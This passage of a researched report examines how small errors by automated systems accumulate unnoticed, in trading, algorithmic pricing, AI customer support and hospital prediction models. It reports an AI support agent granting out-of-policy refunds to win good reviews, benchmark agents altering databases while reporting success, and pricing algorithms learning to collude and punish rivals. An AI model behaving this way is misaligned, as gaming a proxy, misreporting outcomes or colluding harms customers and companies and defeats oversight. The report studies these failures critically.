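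They also suggested a link between these events and the near collapse of the financial system in 2008, in the middle of the period they studied. The ten stocks with the most events all belonged to financial companies, and the researchers compared the events to the tiny cracks that form in an aircraft's fuselage before it breaks. If they were right, the events would be a case of small failures adding up to a large one, but the evidence is weak. Bank shares were unusually volatile in 2008 because investors feared that banks would fail, and volatile shares have more sudden moves whether or not the moves damage anything.

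The cause of the spikes is in dispute too. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined 5,140 of them from four volatile months and mostly blamed the rules of the US market. Those rules required traders to respect the best price on every exchange but did not protect the next-best offers. With an "intermarket sweep order", a trader could take the best offers everywhere and then push the rest of a large order through a single exchange, even if other exchanges had more shares at better prices. About 68% of the events began with such orders. Another 5% came from exchanges automatically forwarding orders, and 28% fitted neither pattern. The rules explain how one order could move a price so far, but not why a trader's software sent such a large order to a market with so few offers.

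Later studies put less blame on fast traders. Henrichs and colleagues looked at 100 heavily traded US stocks in each of two years and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, almost all of them in American Airlines shares. Small investors were driving up the prices of stocks that hedge funds had bet against at the time. Most events came soon after regular trading began or ended, when offers are scarce. Henrichs and colleagues concluded that the most likely cause is a brief shortage of offers, which can happen whether the traders are people or machines. *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms* (Desagre, Laly and Petitjean, 2025) found no evidence that high-frequency traders set off extreme price moves, but found that they made the moves worse by trading in the same direction.

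The harm from these spikes probably does not accumulate much. Golub and colleagues counted 2,760 upward and 2,380 downward spikes, so the price errors go in both directions. Someone who sells during a downward spike loses money to the buyer, while other investors may never notice. The spikes also do some harm to the broader market, because spreads were wider afterward and market makers offered fewer shares. Thousands of small failures can therefore continue for years without building up to a large one.

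### Races worth half a tick

Races between fast traders are the clearest case of tiny costs adding up. Suppose a market maker offers to sell a share at $10.02, and then a rise in the futures market makes the share worth $10.04. The market maker's computer sends a request to cancel the offer, while other firms' computers send orders to accept it. If one of those orders arrives first, the firm that sent it gains two cents at the market maker's expense. Economists call this latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a computer can react. Market makers recover such losses by widening the spread between their buying and selling prices for everyone, including pension funds that take no part in the races.

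For a long time nobody could measure these races directly, because order books record the winner's trade but not the losers' failed attempts. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this problem by obtaining all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange. They had 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The researchers could identify a race when several firms tried to trade at the same price at almost the same moment and some of them failed.

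Each large company's shares had about one race a minute. A race typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average prize was about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change). But races made up about a fifth of all trading, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races work like a tax of about 0.5 basis points (0.005%) on all trading, or 50 cents on a $10,000 purchase. They estimated the total across the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year. The UK total was about £60 million, according to Investment Executive's *HFT costs global markets US$5 billion annually, FCA research finds*.

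The global figure is rough, since it extends results from one exchange in 2015 to countries with different rules and technology. Even if it is several times too high, the cost adds up because it recurs every minute of the trading day and almost always falls on the same side. The cost stayed hidden because ordinary market data left out the losers of the races. The races are not errors in the usual sense, as each firm's software does what its owner wants. The harm comes from a market design that rewards being a millionth of a second faster.

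People can still correct the problem of speed races between trading firms. Exchanges could collect orders for a fraction of a second and match them all at once, so tiny differences in speed would no longer matter. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. The obstacle is persuading exchanges and regulators to make the change, and some of the firms involved earn a lot of money from the current system.

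### Algorithms that keep prices high

Pricing algorithms could cause a similar slow loss of control in ordinary shops. Competitors who agree to keep prices high break the law in most countries, but software might learn to keep prices high without any agreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, tested this with Q-learning, a simple learning method.

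In their basic experiment, two simulated firms sold similar products and chose from 15 possible prices in each round. Each firm's program kept a table with the estimated long-term value of every price, given the prices both firms had charged in the previous round. After each round it updated one entry in the table:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value next round).

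Here α is the speed of learning, and δ is the weight the program gives to future profits. The program usually charged the price with the highest value and sometimes tried a random one, though less and less often. Its instructions did not mention cooperation, and it could not communicate with its competitor.

The researchers measured the result by comparing the firms' profits with those under full competition and under a perfect cartel:

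profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit).

If a firm would earn $100 a day under competition and $150 in a cartel, earning $140 gives it a profit gain of 80%. In most versions of the experiment, the gain was between 70% and 90%. It was lower with more firms, but still above 50% with four.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to their high prices over the next few rounds. The initial cut was unprofitable, and the same threat of retaliation holds human cartels together.

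Critics have questioned how far the result applies to real firms, because the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy and no shop would lose money on random prices for that long. The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices end up much closer to the competitive level if a program also learns from what it would have earned at prices it did not charge. Language models may remove the objection about speed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market, and it settled on high prices within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of its instructions affected how high the prices were.

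The best-known real example is from German petrol stations, which have to report every price change to the authorities. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by Assad, Clark and colleagues, studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to competitors. They also had to consider that stations that adopted it for good commercial reasons might have raised their margins anyway. To reduce this problem, they used decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict whether a station would adopt the software.

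In the 2020 version of the study, margins rose by 9% at stations with competitors nearby and did not rise at stations without any. Where two stations competed only with each other, margins did not change if one of them adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase appeared only about a year later, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. However, the researchers inferred which stations used the software. They also could not see how it worked, so they could not show that it punished price cuts as the programs in the simulations did.

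Similar behaviour may be possible in financial markets. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated trading programs that have some information about a share's true value and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. Heavy trading reveals this information through the price and leaves less profit for everyone, so a cartel would trade cautiously. The programs learned to trade cautiously in two ways. When prices contained little random noise, they learned to punish a competitor that traded too heavily. When there was more noise, punishment did not work, but aggressive trades sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the programs then avoided them too much. Both kinds of caution kept profits high and made prices less informative. The second is harder to deal with under competition law because the programs are not responding to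 each other. But these are only simulations, and real traders use more varied methods and face competitors who could profit by trading more.

If this happens in practice, it fits the first two claims well. A few cents on every litre of petrol add up, and drivers have no ground truth to compare the price with, because nobody can observe what it would have been under full competition. But human dealers did something similar long before AI. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that market makers on the NASDAQ exchange almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, which kept the spread at a quarter of a dollar or more. Spreads in several of the stocks fell sharply soon after newspapers reported the finding. Publicity was enough to start correcting the dealers' pattern, but a learning program would not respond to a newspaper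 report, so someone would have to change its design.

### Similar models at many firms

Regulators worry more about many firms using similar AI models. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* that a weakness in a widely used model could cause many firms to misjudge the same risk and misprice loans. Trading systems could also sell the same assets at the same time, which would make prices fall further. The committee added that a system might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely.

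In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators in the G20 countries, listed correlated trading and dependence on a few AI suppliers among its main concerns. Its October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, looked at how regulators could track these risks. It found that most regulators were at an early stage of doing so, and that their data were incomplete and hard to compare between countries.

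The warning is worth taking seriously because language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and in the flash crash many market makers withdrew at once because their systems had similar safeguards. But traders have a strong incentive to differ, since a strategy that everyone uses soon stops being profitable. Banks that use the same model to judge borrowers have less incentive to differ, and a mistake about a loan may take years to discover. Slow harm from shared errors is therefore more plausible in lending than in trading. For now this is mostly an argument about what could happen, because regulators don't know how many firms rely on the same models for important decisions.

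### Lower costs for investors

However, there is good evidence that automation made trading cheaper. In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange began to update its best prices automatically, which made it easier for algorithms to trade. It introduced the change for different stocks at different times, so Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld could compare stocks with the new system to stocks that did not have it yet. Their paper, *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), found that algorithmic trading narrowed the spreads of large companies' shares, though the results for small companies were less clear. BSI Economics' *What is High-Frequency Trading?* also concludes that research tends to find lower costs for investors, at least in normal conditions.

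The races do not cancel this benefit. Aquilina and colleagues set out to measure the downside of fast trading. Their 17% is the saving available compared with today's automated markets, so it does not imply that trading by hand would be cheaper. An investor can pay half a basis point to the winners of races and still pay much less in total than in 1994, when a NASDAQ dealer might have charged a quarter of a dollar per share.

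The benefit is less reliable when several stocks move sharply at once. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), found that high-frequency traders usually steadied the market when a single stock moved sharply, by buying when others sold or selling when others bought. When several stocks did so together, these traders added to the pressure on prices. High-frequency trading can therefore lower average trading costs while making the worst days worse.

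### What trading halts catch

A well-timed trading halt can work. During the flash crash, a five-second halt gave buyers time to return to the E-mini market. But in the stock market, firms paused independently, which removed offers that other traders needed. Berman compared this to a stadium where half the crowd stands and the other half sits. The SEC therefore approved a rule under which all US exchanges would pause trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. Regulators later replaced the rule with limits that prevent trades at prices too far from a recent average.

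Such rules can cause trouble of their own. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds, according to SEC staff, and some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held. The rules also address the symptom, not necessarily the cause, as Berman acknowledged. Knight's router was sending out far more orders than customers had placed, which was a surer sign of trouble than any price. The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those customers had placed. Such an automatic check could have stopped the router long before Knight's staff found the cause.

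Slow harm almost never triggers a halt. The average spike in Golub and colleagues' sample was 2.45%, well below 10%, and spikes were often over before a person could read the new price. A race moves the price by a tick or so. Software that learns to keep prices high makes them more stable, if anything, and petrol stations have no circuit breakers. To catch these harms, someone has to add up small amounts over months and compare the total with an estimate of what people would have paid in a better market. In London, researchers needed billions of messages that ordinary market data do not include, and they were looking for a pattern they already suspected.

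## Customer service systems

Researchers could add up the cost of trading races because stock exchanges record every message. Companies also keep transcripts of customer service conversations, but a transcript doesn't show whether the answer was right or whether the customer got what they needed. Outsiders also rarely see the transcripts. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from a few disputes and from laboratory tests.

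### Where a support agent can go wrong

An AI support agent is a language model connected to a company's records and tools. Unlike a simple chatbot, it can take actions, such as cancelling an order, as well as answer questions. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent can make a mistake at every step of handling the request, and who might notice the mistake depends on the step where it happens.

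| Step | Typical error | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Assumes something the customer did not say, such as which of two kettles broke | The customer, if the reply is clearly about the wrong kettle |
| Look up the policy | Misses an exception or invents a rule | The customer, but only if someone later contradicts the answer |
| Check the facts | Accepts a claim without looking at the records | Accountants, if such refunds become common |
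| Call a tool | Refunds the wrong order or ignores an error message | The customer, when no money arrives |
| Close the case or pass it on | Marks an unsolved problem as solved | The customer |

In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) observed several of these errors in simulated bank support, where agents had to find the rules in about 700 documents. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the question was about credit cards, although other accounts had referral programmes too. Another customer wanted to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejected increases while a dispute was pending, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer had made them. A third customer claimed that the bank had approved all their disputes. Many agents went ahead with the credits without checking, even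 though the system had just shown that a dispute was still under review.

Whether an error is noticed depends a lot on who loses by it. A customer whose refund never arrives will complain. One who gets a refund the rules do not allow will probably keep quiet, so the loss appears only in the company's accounts. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may believe the answer, and then neither side has any reason to look further.

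### Two stories of silent failure

On 1 March 2026, the US broadcaster CNBC published an article about "silent failure at scale", a phrase from Noe Ramos, a vice president at the software company Agiloft. Ramos argued that small errors can build up for weeks or months because nothing crashes, according to Market Realist's *Expert warns AI's biggest issue isn't the mass layoffs* (2026).

In one of the two cases CNBC described, an AI customer service agent began granting refunds outside the company's policy to get good reviews. The reviews were a proxy for good service, but an agent can also earn them by giving money away. In the other case, a drinks maker's system misread holiday labels and ordered excess production.

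Both stories are plausible, but the public evidence for them is thin. There seem to be no published logs or totals and no statements from the companies, and later accounts differ on who reported the refund case. It is also unclear how the agent could have learned to seek good reviews. A language model does not normally change between conversations, so the company would have had to feed the reviews back into the agent's instructions, notes or training. This would create a feedback loop in which each generous refund led to a good review that encouraged the next refund. Without the number of refunds, nobody can tell whether the harm grew for months or someone stopped it after a week. The drinks maker's error was probably easier to notice because the unwanted drinks would have piled up in a warehouse.

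### Air Canada and Cursor

There is much better evidence for an error that cost one airline passenger about 650 Canadian dollars. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes the details.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot's reply, people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week of booking the first, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

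In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not pay, and it argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

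Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place more than two weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Someone at the airline may have written the wrong text, although later accounts often describe the error as an AI system inventing a policy. A scripted error could be worse for passengers as a group, because the chatbot would give the same wrong answer to everyone who asked the question.

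In April 2025, an AI support bot for Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by the company Anysphere, invented a subscription policy. Some users had found that Cursor logged them out when they switched between computers. When a user asked why, the bot replied by email under the name "Sam" that a subscription covered only one device as a "core security feature", eWeek reported.

Users spread the news on Reddit and Hacker News, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). Anysphere's co-founder Michael Truell publicly corrected the error within days. He said the company had changed its login security and was investigating the problem, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

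In both cases the company could correct the error easily once it knew about it. It is harder to know how many similar errors never reached a tribunal or the press. Moffatt had a screenshot, a clear financial loss and enough patience to pursue the matter for 15 months. Cursor's customers were programmers who compared notes in public. Most people who get a wrong answer have none of these advantages. One error by WordPress's support bot is known only because a customer at the software company Panic posted about it. The bot had invented two settings, which the customer looked for and could not find.

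Suppose a bot handles a million conversations a year and misstates the company's policy in 1% of them. If one such error in 10,000 leads to a lawsuit or a news story, the public hears of one case and misses the other 9,999. It would also hear of one case if the bot made only 100 errors and one in 100 became known. The number of famous cases is therefore almost useless for estimating the error rate. The ruling does not address how many other passengers got the same advice as Moffatt, and neither Air Canada nor Anysphere seems to have published a figure.

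### Repeating the same task

Laboratory tests can measure the error rate directly, because the researchers know the right outcome in advance. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to play the customer of an online shop or an airline. The AI agent being tested gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. The shop's rules allow only the return or the exchange, and the customer prefers whichever saves more money. The agent passes only if it returns the bottle, makes no other changes to the database and tells the customer how much each option would save.

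A support agent handles the same kind of request again and again, so Yao and colleagues also measured how often it succeeds in all of k tries at the same task. As with a chain of steps, if the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability q, all k succeed with probability qᵏ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will serve eight customers in a row without a failure only about 43% of the time. To estimate this probability from n recorded tries with c successes, Yao and colleagues calculated the share of all possible groups of k tries that contain no failure, C(c, k) / C(n, k), and averaged it over all tasks.

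The formula applies to one task at a time and can badly mislead when applied to an average. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and succeeds half the time at the others. Its average success rate is 75%, and applying the formula to that average gives 0.75⁸, or about 10%, as the share of tasks it completes in all eight tries. The actual share is slightly over half, because the agent never fails the easy tasks.

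These are some results from τ-bench, from the bank support test by Shi and colleagues, and from a larger test in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026). The larger test has 507 tasks from shops, hotels, car insurance and companies' internal help desks.

| Test | Model | Success on one try | Success on every try |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, online shop | GPT-4o | 61% | Under 25% (8 tries) |
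| Bank support | GPT-5.2 | 24.7% | 13.4% (4 tries) |
| 507 business tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 tries) |
| 507 business tasks | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 tries) |
| 507 business tasks | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% (20 tries) |

Claude Opus 5 was only nine percentage points ahead of Kimi-K3 on a single try, but 30 points ahead over 20 tries. Its successes were concentrated in 241 tasks that it got right every time, and it succeeded in only about 36% of its tries at the rest. A company can therefore find the tasks that often fail and send them to employees. Kimi-K3 got far fewer tasks right every time, so a company that tested each task only once or twice before launch would miss many of its weaknesses.

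Newer models have nearly solved parts of the older tests. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapted τ-bench for Japan and repaired faulty tasks, which made up about 10% of the airline and shop tasks. In some, the agent had to guess which of several payment cards the customer wanted to use. On the repaired test, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.4% on phone support, 90.7% on airline tasks and 84.5% on shop tasks. Bank support is still difficult. Qwen3.8 Max has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3%, although that is twice the best result Shi and colleagues reported in March 2026.

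Better models also seem to make fewer of the errors that customers would overlook. In the test by Li and colleagues, an average of 80% of failures happened because the agent did not recover from a problem such as a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup. In another 10%, the agent changed the database incorrectly, sometimes while reporting success. These errors made up 28% of failures for o3-pro, an older model, but only 2% for Claude Opus 5, or about 7 in every 1,000 attempts. Hidden errors are probably more common than this, because in some of the 80%, the agent also carried on as if a failed action had worked.

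These scores are not direct estimates of error rates at real companies. The simulated customers in Li and colleagues' test are cooperative and never change their goals, while real customers can be confused or dishonest. But a real company can limit the size of its agent's refunds and have employees approve unusual ones. The scores also compare models only with each other, not with human staff.

### Customers who gave up

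In live customer service, nobody has an answer key for every request. Many companies instead track the containment rate, the share of cases that the system closes without a human:

containment rate = cases closed without a human / all cases.

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a bot and 300 of them reach an employee. The containment rate is 70%. Of the other 700, perhaps 450 get what they need, 150 give up and 100 call back the next day, so the bot solves the problem for only 45% of customers. If the company makes its employees harder to reach, the containment rate rises even though the bot solves no more problems. If the company also records each repeat call as a new case, a single unsolved problem can count as several successes.

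*AI Reliability Debt* (Carter, 2026), an article in the trade publication CX Today, describes companies where containment looks healthy while more and more customers have to call back. It offers no independent measurements of how common this is, and such figures seem to be scarce. A 2023 US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau report on bank chatbots drew on complaints from customers who could not get the help they needed. But complaints come from people who persist, so they also leave out many of those who gave up.

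Individual accounts show how a company could mistake a customer giving up for a success. Melanie Warrick, co-founder of a healthcare start-up, told Goldman that Cursor's support had sent her the same canned reply several times without solving a technical problem. She stopped using the tool. If Cursor counted cases closed without an employee as successes, it may have counted hers as one. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a public comment by an anonymous New York resident about a pharmacy's AI phone system. The resident said it took more than four minutes of yelling to leave a message, and that a customer with an insurance or dosage problem could otherwise only visit the pharmacy or give up on the prescription.

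The scoring of τ-bench had a similar flaw. If an agent kept returning empty replies or malformed tool calls, the software treated this as a technical fault and left the attempt out of the score. Yano and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended half of its airline attempts with an empty reply but still scored 93.3%. When they counted these attempts as failures, its score fell to 28.7%.

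### Better service and returns to human staff

AI can also improve customer service. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and customers asked for a manager less often. Beginners benefited the most. The most experienced workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. Because workers decided whether to use each suggestion, the study is good evidence for using AI to assist staff, but not for replacing them.

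Companies report larger gains. At the cosmetics company L'Oréal, AI tools for human advisers cut the time spent on each case by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Issuing a discount code used to take an adviser about ten minutes and 15 screens. The 64% figure apparently comes from L'Oréal itself and measures speed, not whether customers got the right answer.

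Some companies that replaced staff with AI have changed course. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents and that customers were as satisfied with it as with people. In 2025 its chief executive said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, a problem the satisfaction scores had barely shown. Klarna began hiring human agents again, and Fortune (2025) described it as one of many companies lowering their expectations of AI.

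Australia's Commonwealth Bank reversed course faster. In 2025 it cut 45 customer service jobs in favour of an AI voice system, then apologised within weeks and admitted it still needed the roles, according to Neely's *Where a no gets decided (Customer service)* (2026). The bank had said the system was reducing calls, but the staff union said calls were increasing. Employees could see the extra work, and the bank could still restore the jobs. These reversals are evidence against the claim that companies lose the ability to correct such systems, at least in the first few years.

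Lawmakers are trying to ensure that customers can still reach a person. From 1 January 2027, when a customer asks for a person, businesses in California must try to connect them within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). New York City proposed customer service rules in October 2026. Such rules help customers who know that something has gone wrong, but they do much less for a bereaved passenger who believes a chatbot's false answer that no discount exists and so has no reason to ask for a person.

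## Prediction models and record-keeping tools in hospitals

Hospitals record what happens to each patient, so they should find their software's errors more easily than customer service departments do. But these records can be misleading, because doctors change the outcomes by acting on predictions, and AI tools now write part of the records.

### How a risk score becomes an alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, so many US hospitals use software that continually scores each patient's risk. A common choice is a model from Epic, a health records company that had 42% of the US acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget.

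Developers build such a model from past records that show who developed sepsis. The simplest kind, which Epic used for its first version, gives each measurement a fixed weight:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)).

The x's are measurements such as age or temperature, the w's are their weights, and b sets the starting level. Training finds the weights that best fit the data from past patients. Epic's second version combines many small decision trees instead, and each hospital can train it on its own patients.

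*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run of the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine US hospitals. The researchers trained the model on about 250,000 hospital visits. It then gave every adult patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A hospital has to choose a threshold above which staff receive an alert, because a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

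With a threshold of 9, the model would have flagged 82% of the patients with sepsis and 19% of the others. Because only about 29 in 1,000 patients had sepsis, most alerts would still have been false. For every 1,000 patients, the model would have flagged 24 with sepsis and 187 without it, so only 11% of the flagged patients would have had sepsis. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more cases.

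Mass General Brigham stored the scores without showing them to staff, so it could test the model before anyone relied on it. Even then, it was uncertain which patients had sepsis, because hospitals, researchers and public health agencies define it differently. The same 198,494 visits included 2,366 cases by one definition and 5,832 by another.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The best-known independent test is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, and 2,552 of those stays involved sepsis.

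The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Epic's model scored 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it produced alerts for 6,971 stays, or 18% of all stays, but missed 1,709 sepsis cases. Only about one in eight of the flagged patients had sepsis.

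Doctors often recognised sepsis without an alert, so not all of the 1,709 patients the model missed went untreated. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one the alert might have helped. The study did not measure deaths, so the harm it documents is mostly wasted attention and a false sense of protection.

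Epic had reported much better accuracy. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had begun treatment.

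In other independent tests, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The same model's error rate can differ between hospitals, so a good result at one hospital is weak evidence of how the model will perform at another.

The second version of the sepsis model, released in 2022, is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same health systems. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, about twice the share for the first version.

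The threshold that achieved this was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even with the right threshold, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

By August 2025, nearly three years after the release of the improved second version, 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic. More than 100 health care organisations, many of which run several hospitals, still used the first version, even though its error could be corrected.

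### Cost as a proxy for need

Sometimes a model is good at predicting the wrong thing. US health systems and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but they trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year.

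The algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs, even though race was not among its inputs, because it used cost as a proxy for need. Cost is a tempting proxy because insurers already record it and sicker people usually cost more. But hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients.

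The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. At that cutoff, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of qualifying patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

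That simulation used information about patients' actual health, which no algorithm has in advance. The researchers also trained new algorithms on the same hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when an algorithm predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. This comparison is probably a better guide to what a practical correction could achieve.

Obermeyer and colleagues were able to find the error because they had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and training target, as well as patients' diagnoses and laboratory results. The bias appeared only when they compared the scores with a separate measure of health. Comparing only predicted and actual costs would have revealed almost nothing wrong, since at the median score, care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

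Doctors did little to correct it. They could decide whether to enrol patients whose scores were high but below the automatic cutoff. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that would have been expected if the programme had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score groups would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

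The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients in that group had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then retrained the model to predict a mixture of cost and health, and this change alone cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is among the best-documented cases of an error that ran in the same direction across many patients and that the usual checks missed.

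### When the patients change

Drift can make a model's predictions worse without lowering its headline accuracy. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), researchers trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would need a hospital bed, then ran it on records from 2018 to 2023. On the later records, the AUC rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875, but the average error in the predicted number of beds needed per day rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

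Both results can be true because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that overestimates every patient's risk by the same amount still ranks the patients correctly but predicts too many admissions. Part of the increase is not drift, since models almost always fit their training data better than new data. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Retraining the model every six months raised the AUC to 0.893 and the share of correct predictions from 83% to 86%.

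Sudden drift is easier to notice than gradual drift. Sepsis alerts changed so much during the first wave of COVID-19 that one hospital temporarily switched them off, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Drift is not inevitable. Dutta and colleagues found none at Mass General Brigham, though their test lasted less than six months.

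### Saved patients who look like false alarms

Retraining is the usual remedy for drift, but it can make a successful model worse. Suppose that 1,000 patients have a pattern of blood results that, without treatment, would lead to kidney failure in 400 of them. A model flags all 1,000, and treatment prevents 300 of the failures. The records now show kidney failure in only 100 of these patients, so retraining that ignores the treatment would count the 300 prevented cases as false alarms.

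If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model will estimate the risk at 10% instead of 40% and may stop flagging such patients. Doctors would then treat fewer of them, and kidney failures would rise again. In this simple example, another round of retraining would restore the alerts. A feedback loop can make a model alternate between performing well and performing badly without the harm growing indefinitely.

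Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this problem in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the treatments worked. In each case, they set the models to flag 90% of the patients who would have the bad outcome, then measured specificity, the share of the other patients whom a model doesn't flag.

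A model that predicted deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. Models could also worsen each other's performance. A new model of deaths, built after a kidney injury model had already influenced treatment, lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When both models operated at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

These losses were simulated, and real hospitals rarely know how often doctors follow a prediction. Vaid and colleagues retrained the model that predicts deaths only once, so their results cannot show whether the damage would grow or level off. They found no updating method that worked in every case, and concluded that hospitals may have to record how staff use predictions. Developers could then tell false alarms from correct warnings that led to life-saving treatment.

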